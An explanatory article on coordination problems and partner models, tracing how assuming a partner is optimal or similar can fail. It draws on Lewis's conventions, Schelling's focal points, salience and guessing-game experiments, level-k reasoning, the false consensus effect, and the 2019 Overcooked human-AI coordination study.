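# Assuming an optimal or similar partner: how false assumptions about other agents make coordination fail

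## What an agent assumes about its partner, and why shared rewards make errors costly

In game theory and artificial intelligence research, a coordination problem is a situation in which several agents (people, robots or programs) all gain by fitting their actions together and can do so in more than one way. To choose well, an agent needs some expectation of what the others will do. Without observing its partner, it can assume that the partner will act optimally, or that the partner will act as it would itself. Either assumption can be false, and agents that rely on a false one can score far lower than they do with partners who fit it. Philosophers and economists have studied this problem among people since the 1960s. It became pressing in machine learning around 2019, when researchers began to pair people with programs that had learned to cooperate only with their own copies.

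### Policies, partner models and conventions

A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in every situation it may meet. A driver who always brakes at an amber light has a policy, and so does one who brakes two times in three. A partner model is what an agent expects its partner to do in each situation. A designer may write this model down, or training may build it in implicitly. In a traffic example from the Stanford AI Lab, an autonomous car is about to turn right while a human driver approaches the light. The car should turn if the human will stop, but wait if the human may try to make the light.

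A best response is the policy that scores highest against a given partner policy. For a driver who wants to turn, the best response is to turn if the other driver stops and to wait otherwise. The agent wants the best response to what its partner really does, but it can only compute the best response to its model of the partner, which may differ from the real partner. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which each policy is a best response to the others, so no agent gains by changing alone. Traffic in which everyone keeps to the right is an example.

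In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward, so they have no conflicts of interest, but they can still fail to coordinate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) illustrates this with two friends who want to have dinner together at either Luigi's or Fabio's and don't care which. Each gets 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. Meeting at either restaurant is equally good, so the payoffs don't help them choose between the two.

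If the friends dine together every week, they will probably settle into a habit. The philosopher David Lewis built his account of such habits in *Convention* (1969), and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes that account as arguably still the received view in philosophy, with greetings as a standard case: some groups shake hands, some bow, some kiss on the cheek. For Lewis, a regularity in how a population behaves in a recurring situation is a convention when five things hold:

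1. Everyone conforms to it.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions.
4. Everyone prefers that all conform, provided that at least all but one do.
5. There is some other regularity, incompatible with this one, that everyone would prefer all to follow if at least all but one followed it.

All this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The fourth clause is stronger than the condition for a Nash equilibrium, which is only that I have no reason to deviate myself. In a Lewis convention, I also don't want you to deviate. The fifth clause makes conventions arbitrary.

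Philosophers have criticized nearly every part of this definition, and Tyler Burge's objection, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, matters here. Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, as a matter of religion, that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that their language is still conventional, because with comparable effort they could have learned another that served as well. On his view, the arbitrariness lies in the situation, and nobody has to be aware of it. The useful definition for trained programs is this looser one, in which a convention is a regularity that solves a coordination problem although another would have served as well, whether or not the participants know about the alternative. Newcomers are often in a similar position. *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* points out that a person who starts driving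 in an unfamiliar country may find it surprisingly hard to work out whether a convention is in operation, and which.

Three more terms describe where an agent's partners come from. Self-play means training or scoring an agent with copies of itself as partners. Cross-play means scoring it with partners that were trained or built separately. Two singers who have each rehearsed a duet with a recording of their own voice may find, when they sing together, that they breathe in different places. Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with a new partner without earlier contact or further training. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, framed it as a problem for designers who cannot consult one another, such as several firms whose self-driving cars must deal with each other daily in traffic situations that none of the firms foresaw.

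### Optimal and similar are different assumptions

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) warned about agents that take their partner "to be optimal or similar to them". These are two different assumptions. Two beginners who make the same mistakes in the same order are similar without being optimal, and they may work together fairly well. A British driver and a French driver can both be excellent, but if each keeps to the side used at home, they will collide on a road where neither knows the local rule.

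Assuming that the partner is optimal fails when the partner makes mistakes, but it also fails when nobody does. Suppose that each of the two diners knows the other to be perfectly rational and perfectly informed about the payoffs. Going to Luigi's is optimal if the other goes there, and the same is true of Fabio's, so the assumption doesn't predict which restaurant the other will choose. If both toss a coin, they meet half the time. If they must match on three such choices (which restaurant, which entrance, which of two sittings), independent coin tosses succeed one time in eight. When they miss each other, neither has made a mistake, because each has carried out half of a different optimal plan.

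An agent that assumes its partner is similar can predict that the partner will do whatever it would do itself. This prediction is correct and removes the tie if the partner is an exact copy, but it fails if the partner broke the tie the other way. Symmetry breaking means choosing among options that differ only in their labels, and Hu and colleagues traced the problem with self-play to it. Agents that train together can coordinate on how to break a game's symmetries, but nothing makes separately trained agents break them the same way.

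Assuming that a partner is similar can also fail when the two need to act differently, as in another of Lewis's examples, a dropped phone call. If both people call back, both get a busy signal, and if both wait, nobody calls. Two people who reason identically and see no difference between their positions will do the same thing and fail. They need a rule that assigns different actions to different roles, such as the one Lewis remembered from Oberlin in his youth, that the original caller calls back. It therefore helps to assume that the partner follows the same *policy*, including what it assigns to each role, but this assumption fails with a partner from a town where the receiver calls back.

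Self-play builds in both assumptions. The agent trains only with itself, which builds in similarity, and training pushes that partner toward high scores, which builds in something close to optimality. When the agent later does badly with a person, we can't tell from the low score alone which assumption was wrong. The person may have made a mistake, or may have followed a good plan that the agent had never seen. The first problem calls for a model of human error, and the second for a way to learn arbitrary conventions or avoid them.

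### One tree, two games

Carroll and colleagues use two small games to explain why a false partner model should matter more in cooperation than in competition. In both, an AI moves left or right, then a human moves left or right, and the game ends with a number. In the competitive version, the AI wants a high number and the human wants a low one, while in the common-payoff version both want a high number. When the payoffs from their example are put on a single tree, the AI's left move leads to 1 or 8 and its right move leads to 3 or 7.

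In the competitive game, the AI assumes an optimal opponent, one who will always pick the smaller number. Left is then worth 1 and right is worth 3, so the AI goes right and expects 3. The human picks the wrong leaf, so the AI gets 7 instead.

In the cooperative game, the AI again assumes that the human is optimal, which now means that the human will pick the larger number. Under that assumption, left is worth 8 and right is worth 7, so the AI goes left. The human makes a mistake again, and both get 1, the lowest payoff in the tree.

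The size of the drop depends on how often the human slips. Let the human in the cooperative game pick the better leaf with probability $p$, whichever branch the AI has chosen. Then

$$\text{left} = 8p + 1(1-p) = 1 + 7p, \qquad \text{right} = 7p + 3(1-p) = 3 + 4p.$$

Going left is better only when $1 + 7p > 3 + 4p$, or $p > 2/3$. An AI that assumes $p = 1$ always goes left. The table compares that AI's average reward with the reward it expected and with the average reward it would have received from the better branch with the same human.

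| Human picks the better leaf with probability | Going left pays | Going right pays | Shortfall from the expected 8 | Loss from choosing left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 5.67 | 5.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2 |

The last two columns are easy to confuse. With a human who errs half the time, the AI scores 3.5 points less than it expected, but an AI with a perfect model of this human would have scored only half a point more. The other 3 points are lost to the human's mistakes, and no partner model can recover them. Even in the worst row, where the AI expects 8 points and gets 1, an AI with a correct model would have scored only 3. The drop in score from self-play to play with people therefore overstates the loss caused by the false assumption. Carroll and colleagues accounted for this in their experiments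 with the cooking game Overcooked by training a comparison agent directly with the simulated human it would later play with.

Being too pessimistic about the partner can also reduce the reward. In the table, an AI that wrongly believes $p = 0.5$ will go right, and with a flawless human it will collect 7 instead of the available 8.

### A floor in one game, a ceiling in the other

The contrast between the two trees is general and follows from one inequality. Let $u(x, y)$ be the agent's payoff when it plays policy $x$ and the other player plays $y$, and let $(x^*, y^*)$ be an equilibrium. By definition, the other player cannot gain by leaving $y^*$.

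In a two-player zero-sum game the other player's payoff is $-u$. That the opponent cannot gain by deviating therefore means

$$u(x^*, y) \ge u(x^*, y^*) \quad \text{for every } y.$$

Whatever the opponent does, skilled or clumsy, familiar or bizarre, the agent gets at least its equilibrium payoff. This is the minimax guarantee. (John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game of this kind has such a value, provided that players may randomise.) In a common-payoff game the partner's payoff is $u$ itself, and the very same condition becomes

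$$u(x^*, y) \le u(x^*, y^*) \quad \text{for every } y.$$

With shared rewards, the equilibrium payoff is the maximum, rather than the minimum, that the team can get when only the partner deviates. Any such deviation leaves the team's payoff unchanged or lowers it, and the equilibrium condition doesn't limit how far it can fall.

The equilibria of two-player zero-sum games are also interchangeable. If two programs have each learned an equilibrium policy, but from different equilibria, the pair still forms an equilibrium with the same value, so the programs don't need to break ties the same way. In the restaurant game they do, because the players get no reward if one follows the Luigi's equilibrium and the other follows the Fabio's equilibrium.

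Carroll and colleagues proposed that programs trained only against other programs did so well against human experts at Go and StarCraft because the games are competitive. The guarantee behind this hypothesis applies to exact equilibria, which trained networks only approximate, and it fails with three or more players even when the payoffs sum to zero. The success of mixed teams of humans and programs at Dota and Capture the Flag seems to contradict the hypothesis, but Carroll and colleagues suspected that those teams did well mainly because of the programs' individual skill.

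A cautious agent can still guarantee itself some payoff in a common-payoff game. It can go right on the tree and get 3 for certain, or toss a coin between the restaurants and meet its friend half the time on average, wherever the friend goes. But an agent that chooses the policy with the best worst case is treating its partner as an enemy. For a partner who shares the agent's goal, that assumption is about as false as assuming perfection. In the restaurant game, tossing a coin gives up half the available payoff with any friend whose habits the agent could have learned.

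### How much a wrong model can cost

Without an equilibrium guarantee, an agent has to rely on the accuracy of its partner model. Suppose that, for each action the agent might take, the model's predictions are within total variation distance $e$ of the truth, meaning that the probability it assigns to any set of partner actions is off by at most $e$. If the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs is $R$, then in a single decision an agent that best-responds to its model loses at most $2eR$ in expected payoff compared with one that best-responds to the truth.

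Shifting an amount $e$ of probability changes the expected payoff of any fixed action by at most $eR$. An agent using the model can therefore underestimate the payoff of the best action by up to $eR$ and overestimate that of another action by up to $eR$. Because the agent picks the action that looks best, the true expected payoff of its choice can be up to $2eR$ below that of the best action.

The bound is very loose on the game tree. With $p = 0.6$, the error is 0.4 and the span is 7, so the bound allows a loss of 5.6, but the actual loss is only 0.2. The bound is tight when the agent thinks two options are nearly tied. Suppose a diner thinks the probability of finding her friend at Luigi's is 0.49, when it is really 0.69. She goes to Fabio's and meets him with probability 0.31 instead of 0.69, a loss of 0.38 against a bound of 0.40. A moderate misjudgment therefore does little harm when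 one option is clearly better, but a lot when the payoff depends entirely on the partner's choice.

A clash of conventions produces the largest possible error on this scale, which is 1. If an agent is certain that its partner will go to Luigi's, but the partner always goes to Fabio's, the bound allows the loss of the entire payoff. By this measure, a competent partner with a different convention is further from the agent's model than a partner who follows the expected convention but makes a mistake a third of the time.

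The possible loss grows with the length of the game. If the model is off by at most $e$ at every move, the predicted and actual course of a game of $T$ moves can differ by up to $Te$, and the total payoff can span $TR$, so the same argument gives a bound of $2T^2eR$. With an error of one per cent per move, the bound equals the full payoff range at fifty moves, so from then on it rules nothing out. This is a worst case, and play may go much better. The bound also assumes that the model is equally good in every situation, but a model learned from records of play is likely to be least reliable in situations that the records seldom contain, and early misunderstandings lead to those situations.

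### Earlier statements of the problem

Artificial intelligence researchers had posed both halves of the question before deep learning researchers took it up. Craig Boutilier's *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (1996) dealt with agents that share one utility function and act over many steps. Each agent can compute the optimal joint plans, but when several plans tie, even optimal partners still have to choose the same one. Boutilier discussed conventions that a designer imposes in advance, which he also called social laws, and conventions that the agents learn. He treated the choice as local, so agents could settle it state by state instead of agreeing on an entire plan at once.

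In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) considered partners who may be neither optimal nor similar. Their example is a cyclist badly hurt in a foreign park. The strangers who run to help share a goal, but not all of them share a language, and nobody knows who has a phone or first-aid training. The researchers set the challenge of building one agent that can collaborate well with teammates it has never met and cannot reprogram. To compare two candidate agents, they proposed drawing a competent team from a pool, replacing a random member with each candidate in turn, and adding up the scores over many draws. People adapt to unfamiliar teammates in this way when they join a pick-up game of soccer. A good player moves to the centre of the field among weaker players and looks for a supporting role among stronger ones.

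Stone and colleagues wrote that an agent whose teammate has a fixed strategy should learn that strategy and play the best response, which may not be obvious. In their example, taken from Stone and Kraus, a teacher and a learner take turns pulling the arms of a slot machine, and both players' payoffs count equally. The teacher knows what every arm pays on average. The learner doesn't know this and can't pull the best arm, so it always pulls whichever of its available arms has the highest average so far. The teacher can sometimes increase their combined payoff by pulling an inferior arm, purely to show the learner what that arm yields. A teacher that assumed the learner was a fully informed, optimal player would see no reason to do this.

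Ad hoc teamwork usually lets the agent learn about its teammates as they play. Zero-shot coordination, as Hu and colleagues define it, doesn't allow this because training fixes the policy before the partners meet. In exchange, it narrows the range of partners by assuming that other designers also prepared their agents to meet strangers. This is still a model of the partner, and people who have never thought about coordinating with strangers may not fit it.

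## How people coordinate without talking

People who cannot communicate often coordinate much better than they would by choosing at random. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the best-known early evidence in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people in New Haven, Connecticut, where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if they had not agreed on a place or time. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. When he asked 42 people to match an unseen partner on heads or tails, 36 chose heads. Two people drawn at random from that group would match 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if they tossed coins.

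Schelling called an option a focal point if it stands out to all the players, so that each can expect the others to expect it. Players might choose noon over eleven as a meeting time, or heads over tails, even though matching on either option has the same payoff. They choose by the options' names, which a description of the payoffs alone leaves out.

### Picking and matching

Schelling's polls don't show whether people were coordinating, because most people may just say "heads" when someone mentions a coin. To test this, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, put the same questions to two groups. One group of 88 people could give any answer they liked, while the other group of 90 had to try to give the same answer as a partner they could not identify or contact.

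| Question | Most common answer, picking freely | Most common answer, trying to match |
|---|---|---|
| Any year | 1971 (8.0%) | 1990 (61.1%) |
| Any day of the year | 25 December (5.7%) | 25 December (44.4%) |
| Any positive number | 7 (11.4%) | 1 (40.0%) |
| Any flower | Rose (35.2%) | Rose (66.7%) |
| Any colour | Blue (38.6%) | Red (58.9%) |
| Any boy's name | John (9.1%) | John (50.0%) |
| Heads or tails | Heads (76.1%) | Heads (86.7%) |

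Schelling's heads-or-tails question was a poor test, since three quarters of the free pickers also said heads. The effect was much larger on the open-ended questions. No day of the year attracted more than five of the 88 free pickers, so two of them chosen at random would name the same day less than 5 per cent of the time. Among the matchers, the rate was at least 19 per cent, counting only pairs who both named Christmas Day. When the question asked for a year, the rate was at most 7 per cent for the free pickers and at least 37 per cent for the matchers.

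The matchers succeeded because they assumed their partners were similar to them, which was roughly true. They lived in the same country and knew it, so a person who noticed that Christmas stood out among the days of the year had good reason to think their partner would notice it too. The same reasoning, done just as carefully, would have been much less useful with a partner who kept a different calendar.

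Players projected more than their own taste onto their partners, though. Mehta and colleagues distinguished three kinds of salience. An answer has primary salience if it comes to a player's mind first, and secondary salience if she chooses it because she expects it to come to her partner's mind first. It has Schelling salience if it is picked out by a rule that would work well if both players followed it, such as "name the smallest" for positive numbers or "name the present year" for years.

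The table gives some evidence for the third kind. If the matchers had correctly predicted what free pickers say and copied it, they would have settled on 7 and blue, but they settled on 1 and red. They may have wrongly believed that 1 and red were the popular picks. But a mistake of that kind seems unlikely to explain why they chose 1990, which is an odd year to expect others to favour but an obvious one to coordinate on for people answering in that year.

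### When the two players want slightly different things

In all of these questions, both players care only about matching. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) tested what happens when each player also has a slight preference about where to match. Participants chose between the Sears Tower, then the tallest building in Chicago, and the much less famous AT&T Building. The stakes were imaginary, and the instructions, published in a web appendix, told participants to imagine a game with a randomly matched University of Chicago student. When both players would receive the same amount for matching at either building, 90 per cent of 60 people chose the Sears Tower, which implies that two of them paired at random would match 82 per cent of the time.

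In another version, meeting at one building would have paid one player 101 dollars and the other 100, and meeting at the second building would have reversed the amounts. Only 60 per cent of 99 people chose the Sears Tower. If that share was the same in both roles, two players would match 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if they chose by tossing coins. A one-dollar difference had nearly eliminated the advantage of a famous name, even though each player still stood to lose at least 100 dollars if they failed to meet.

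Crawford and colleagues found the same weakness in games for real money with options labelled X and Y. When matching paid both players 5 dollars, 76 per cent chose X, which implies a match rate of 64 per cent. The rate fell to 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from coin flips, when matching on X paid one player 5.10 dollars and the other 5, and matching on Y reversed the amounts. Most players in each role had chosen the option that paid their partner more. When the amounts were 6 and 5 dollars, most chose the option that paid them more, and the rate was 46 per cent.

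This doesn't seem to happen because people are careless about small sums. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) varied the stakes and found that higher ones improved coordination on the salient label when the payoffs were equal but made no difference when they were unequal. They suggest that people may reason differently in the two kinds of game. With equal payoffs, players may ask what the pair should do, which economists call team reasoning, while with unequal payoffs each may try to predict what the other will do, given that their interests differ.

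Focal points also depend on labels referring to the same things for both players. Suppose an organiser hides the buildings' names and gives each player two buttons marked 1 and 2, wired to the buildings at random and separately for each player. Even if both players reason alike and press 1 because it is salient, they will meet only half the time, because button 1 may stand for a different building for each of them.

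### Two-thirds of the average

The other common assumption, that everyone else is rational, does badly in a guessing contest from *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995). In groups of 15 to 18, each person wrote down a number from 0 to 100. The person closest to two-thirds of the group's average won 20 German marks, about 13 dollars at the time, and people who tied shared the prize. The players compete rather than work together, but the contest is relevant because success depends almost entirely on predicting the others.

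Someone who expects the others to choose at random will expect an average of 50 and answer 33. If the others have all thought of that, the best answer is 22, and if they have thought of that too, it is 15. After $n$ steps the answer is

$$50 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^n,$$

which shrinks toward 0. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. In any other candidate, whoever names the highest number is above two-thirds of the average and would improve their chances by going lower.

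A player who believes that everyone is rational, and that everyone believes this of everyone else, will therefore choose 0. None of Nagel's 67 participants did so in the first round. Their average choice was 36.73, so the winning target was about 25. Nearly half of the choices were close to 33 or 22, and at most a tenth were three or more steps down the chain. About 10 per cent of the participants chose a number above 67, which cannot be two-thirds of any possible average.

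The mathematically optimal answer, 0, would have won nothing. The minimax guarantee doesn't apply to a contest among 17 people. If all 17 choose 0, each gets a seventeenth of the prize, but a player who is the only one to choose 0 while the others average 37 gets none of it.

The groups played four rounds and learned the results after each. By the last round, the median choice in the four groups had dropped to between 3 and 10. Nagel found little sign that the participants had learned to reason more deeply. In every round, the most common choice was still about two steps down from the previous round's average. Choices fell because the participants started from a lower average each time.

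Nagel also ran the game with a multiplier of four-thirds, in which everyone choosing 100 is an equilibrium. Choices rose, and by the second round 100 was already the best reply to the others' choices. In the fourth round, 68 per cent chose it. Most people reached the equilibrium choice when the best answer stayed the same for a few rounds, whereas with a multiplier of two-thirds, the best answer fell each time the group's choices did.

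### How many steps people take

Level-k reasoning models this behaviour. A level-0 player chooses without strategy, for instance at random. A level-1 player plays the best response to level 0, a level-2 player the best response to level 1, and so on. Each player above level 0 calculates correctly but assumes that all the others reason exactly one step less.

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, changed the last assumption. In their model, a player who takes $k$ steps expects a mixture of people who take 0, 1 and so on up to $k-1$ steps. The player knows the relative sizes of these groups but overlooks anyone who thinks as far or further. The share of the population that takes $k$ steps follows a Poisson distribution,

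$$f(k) = \frac{e^{-\tau}\tau^k}{k!},$$

where $\tau$ is the average number of steps. Over 24 sets of data from the guessing game, the median estimate of $\tau$ was 1.61. Values between 1 and 2 fitted nearly a hundred games of various kinds, and Camerer and colleagues suggested 1.5 as a general-purpose value.

With $\tau = 1.5$, a two-step thinker expects 40 per cent of the others to be at step 0, averaging 50, and 60 per cent to be at step 1, choosing 33.3. The expected average is then 40, and two-thirds of that is 26.7. Repeating the calculation for further steps, and ignoring a player's own small effect on the average, gives these choices:

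| Steps | Share of players | Choice under level-k | Choice under cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

Under the cognitive hierarchy model, a population of this kind would choose about 33.5 on average, so the target would be about 22. Players who take many steps in that model choose numbers close to the target, because the more steps they take, the more of the real population they take into account. Under level-k, taking more steps eventually moves players away from the target. The four-step player chooses 9.9 because they assume everyone else takes three steps, when most take one or two.

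It is harder to tell which model describes people better. Camerer and colleagues report that the version in which everyone else is one step behind fits about as well overall, although it makes implausible predictions in some games. They found that a version in which players recognise that others think as far as they do fitted worse on five sets of data. So the people in these experiments seem to have behaved more as if they were a step ahead of everyone than as if their partners reasoned as far as they did.

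Neither model explains why people stop where they do. Someone may choose 33 because she cannot reason any further, or because she has reasoned all the way to 0 but doubts that the others will. The two-player version of the game helps to separate these explanations. With two players, two-thirds of the average is always closer to the lower number, so 0 wins or ties whatever the other person chooses, and beliefs about the partner don't matter. Camerer and colleagues found more zeros with two players than with three, but far fewer than their model predicts. Some of the shortfall must therefore come from people failing to work out the game, so a person's choice in the larger game is an unreliable guide to what she expects of others.

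The starting point matters as much as the number of steps. If level 0 chooses at random, level 1 has no reason to prefer one restaurant, day or building to another, and the models cannot produce a focal point. They need a level 0 that leans toward something. Crawford and colleagues suggested a version in which level 0 leans slightly toward the option that pays it more, and this accounts for the odd reversal in their X and Y games. Suppose a level-1 player believes that the partner will go for the partner's own favourite with probability $q$. Following the partner there pays the lower amount $l$ with probability $q$, and insisting on one's own favourite pays the higher amount $h$ with probability $1-q$. Following is better when

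$$q > \frac{h}{h+l}.$$

With payoffs of 5.10 and 5 dollars the threshold is 0.505, and with 6 and 5 it is 0.545. A player who puts $q$ at 0.53 will give way in the first game and insist in the second, as most participants did. If both players reason like this, they fail to coordinate in both games. This explanation fits the data, but it relies on a narrow range of beliefs that nobody measured directly.

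### Oneself as evidence about others

Psychologists have studied the habit of projecting one's own choices onto other people mostly as an error. Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House named it in *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977). They asked students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board with a slogan such as "Eat at Joe's", and then to estimate how many of their fellow students would agree to do it. The average estimate was about 62 per cent among those who agreed and about 33 per cent among those who refused. Both groups were estimating the same number, so at least one was far off, and each group's estimate leaned towards its own choice.

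Robyn Dawes replied in *Statistical Criteria for Establishing a Truly False Consensus Effect* (1989) that such a gap is what sound inference would produce. Each student has observed at least one member of the student body, namely herself. Suppose that beforehand she considers every possible share of willing students, from none to all, equally likely. She then finds that she is willing. If the true share is $\theta$, the probability of this observation is $\theta$, so Bayes' rule gives larger values of $\theta$ proportionally more weight, and her new estimate is

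$$\int_0^1 \theta \cdot 2\theta \, d\theta = \frac{2}{3}.$$

By the same argument, a student who refuses should estimate one third. Each student should take her own choice into account because it is the only data she has. The two estimates, 67 and 33 per cent, are very close to what Ross and colleagues found.

Dawes's argument shows that the gap between the groups need not be a mistake, but it doesn't show that people weigh the evidence correctly. One's own choice should count for much less once other evidence is available. If a student has watched 20 others choose, and ten chose as she did, she should estimate from their choices alone that 50 per cent of people agree with her, under the same starting assumption. Counting her own choice should raise this only to 52 per cent. Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement tested people in this position in *The Truly False Consensus Effect* (1994). They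 found that people still gave their own response more weight than a stranger's, even though the two were equally informative. Stephen Hoch, however, had found in 1987 that many people would have predicted others more accurately if they had projected more. How much people should project depends on how similar they are to the others and on what else they know about them.

How well people can predict others from their own choices also depends on whether they belong to the same population. Dawes's calculation treats the student as a random draw from the group she is judging, which is reasonable when she is judging other students at her own university. New Haven's trains ran into Grand Central, so Schelling's respondents could learn something about one another from where they would have gone themselves, but they would have learned less about a partner who always reached the city by ferry.

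## The 2019 Overcooked study: agents trained with copies of themselves meet people

Schelling's respondents could predict one another because they had grown up with the same stations, clocks and calendars. A program that has only played with copies of itself shares no such background with a person. Carroll and colleagues tested how well such programs cooperate in a cooking game, first with simulated people and then with 60 real people.

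A reviewer objected that robotics researchers had already been planning with models of imperfect humans, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this in their paper. Their new contribution was to test deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns a policy by trial and error. Programs trained with this method had beaten experts at Go and StarCraft.

### The kitchen

Overcooked is a video game in which players run a kitchen together. The researchers' simplified version has two cooks on a small grid and three kinds of object: onions, dishes and soups. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery gives both players 20 points, so this is a common-payoff game. At each step, both players simultaneously choose one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stay put, or interact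 with whatever is in front of them. A test game lasts 400 steps.

The cooks have to divide up the tasks, and they also have to keep out of each other's way. The five layouts vary these demands:

- Cramped Room is a small shared space in which the cooks easily bump into each other.
- Asymmetric Advantages puts one cook in a better position to fill the pots and the other in a better position to deliver soups, so the pair does best if each cook takes the job that suits their side.
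- Coordination Ring makes the cooks travel between opposite corners of a ring-shaped passage, where they can meet head-on.
- Forced Coordination removes the risk of collisions, but neither cook can deliver a soup alone.
- Counter Circuit rewards a less obvious plan, in which the cooks pass onions across a counter instead of carrying them all the way round.

HumanCompatibleAI's *Overcooked-AI*, the public release of the game, includes code for generating more layouts, and later researchers have used the game as a benchmark.

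### Copying people from a few games

To give an agent a more realistic partner model, the researchers used behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict a recorded person's action from the current state of the game. The network gives a probability for each of the six actions, and a program that chooses its moves at random according to these probabilities will play roughly as the people did. The program is less reliable in situations that the records don't cover.

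The records came from pairs of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, who played for about 1,200 steps in each layout. The researchers discarded games that ended early and games in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could have scored alone. In Cramped Room, the cut-off was 220 points, or 11 soups. This left between 12 and 17 games per layout, all from people who had made a reasonable attempt at the task.

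The researchers split these records of human play at random into two halves and trained a separate clone on each. Agents could train with one clone. The other, the human proxy, stood in for people in tests. If the same clone had done both jobs, an agent might have scored well only because it had learned that clone's quirks.

Each clone learned from only six to nine games, so the researchers gave it 64 hand-picked features, such as its distance from the nearest onion and the nearest empty pot, instead of the full grid. The clones still sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that made a clone take a random action after three steps in the same position. They trained five versions of each clone and chose one of each by hand so that the proxy scored slightly higher than the training clone. They wanted this gap because a clone usually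 plays a little worse than the person it copies.

In Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, most clones paired with themselves scored about as well as an average person, but in the other two layouts they did much worse. Clones that match people's scores may still play differently. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared the paths of clones and people in three of the layouts and found that the clones covered only part of the range of human play, so an agent can do well with a proxy and still be unprepared for some people. Both clones came from the same pool of games, so the training clone probably resembled the proxy more than it resembled a new person, which made the simulated test easier than the test with people.

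### What each agent expects of its partner

The researchers compared six ways of producing a teammate, each with its own partner model.

| Agent | How it chooses its moves | Partner it expects |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent | Learns by reinforcement with a copy of itself | A copy of itself |
| Population agent | Learns by reinforcement in a small group of agents | A member of that group |
| Coupled planner | Plans for both players, takes its own first step, then plans again | A player who follows the same near-optimal plan |
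| Clone | Imitates recorded people | None computed; it acts as people did with other people |
| Clone-trained agent | Learns by reinforcement with the training clone | The training clone |
| Planner with a clone | Searches for the best plan given the clone's likeliest moves | A clone that always makes its likeliest move |

Population-based training adds other partners to make an agent less dependent on the habits of its own copy. The researchers trained three agents in all possible pairs and, after each round, replaced the worst with a copy of the best that had slightly altered training settings. But the variety among partners is limited because they all learned together and the copying makes them more alike.

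The clone-trained agent treats its partner as a part of the kitchen that moves according to fixed probabilities. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) calls this training method behavioural cloning play. An agent paired with a competent clone from the start may learn to stand back and let the clone earn the points. The 2019 researchers therefore began with self-play and gradually replaced the copy with the clone in every layout except Forced Coordination, where one cook can't earn anything alone. In those layouts, even the agent designed for people learned its basic kitchen skills under the assumption that its partner was like itself.

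### Results with the simulated person

The researchers paired each learned agent with the human proxy for 100 games in each of five training runs. The self-play and population agents, which had scored very well with partners like themselves, scored much worse with the proxy. They struggled even to match the plain clone, which was trained only to imitate. The clone-trained agent scored higher than both the self-play and population agents.

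The score of the comparison agent trained with the proxy itself, which the researchers called the "gold standard", makes it possible to split the fall in the self-play agent's score into parts. Let $S$ be the score of two self-play copies and $L$ the score of a self-play agent with the proxy. Let $G$ be the score of the gold-standard agent with the proxy, and $M$ that of the clone-trained agent with the proxy. Then

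$$S - L = (S - G) + (G - M) + (M - L).$$

The part $S - G$ comes mostly from the proxy's slowness and mistakes. The part $G - M$ is the score lost by training with a clone that differs from the proxy. The part $M - L$ is the score gained by using a rough model based on fewer than ten games, which brought the agent considerably closer to the gold standard.

The accuracy of this split depends on the training behind each score, because reinforcement learning doesn't always find the best response. In one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, a team with the human proxy outscored two copies of the self-play agent. The researchers concluded that the proxy's role there was hard to learn through reinforcement learning. In the other position, the clone-trained agent had learned to leave most of the hard work to its partner.

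### The planner and the assumption of optimality

When a trained network scores low, the cause could be a false partner model or poor training. The coupled planner avoids this ambiguity because its partner model is explicit and it can compute a plan from any state of the kitchen, including states that never come up in self-play.

The paper traces the error in a situation from Asymmetric Advantages:

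1. One soup is ready, and another pot still needs an onion. The person is better placed to fill pots, and the planner is better placed to deliver, so the best plan is for the person to fetch an onion while the planner fetches a dish.
2. The person is standing near the dishes and goes to pick one up, intending to deliver the soup.
3. The planner expects the person to turn round for the onion, so it keeps moving towards its own dish dispenser.
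4. Both cooks are now after a dish for the same soup, and nobody is filling the other pot.

Replanning after every step doesn't fix this. The planner updates the person's position, but the new plan still assumes that the person will do whatever is best for the team from there, even if they have repeatedly done something else. Much of the loss seemed to come from walking, because the planner assumed perfectly efficient movement and people play much more slowly.

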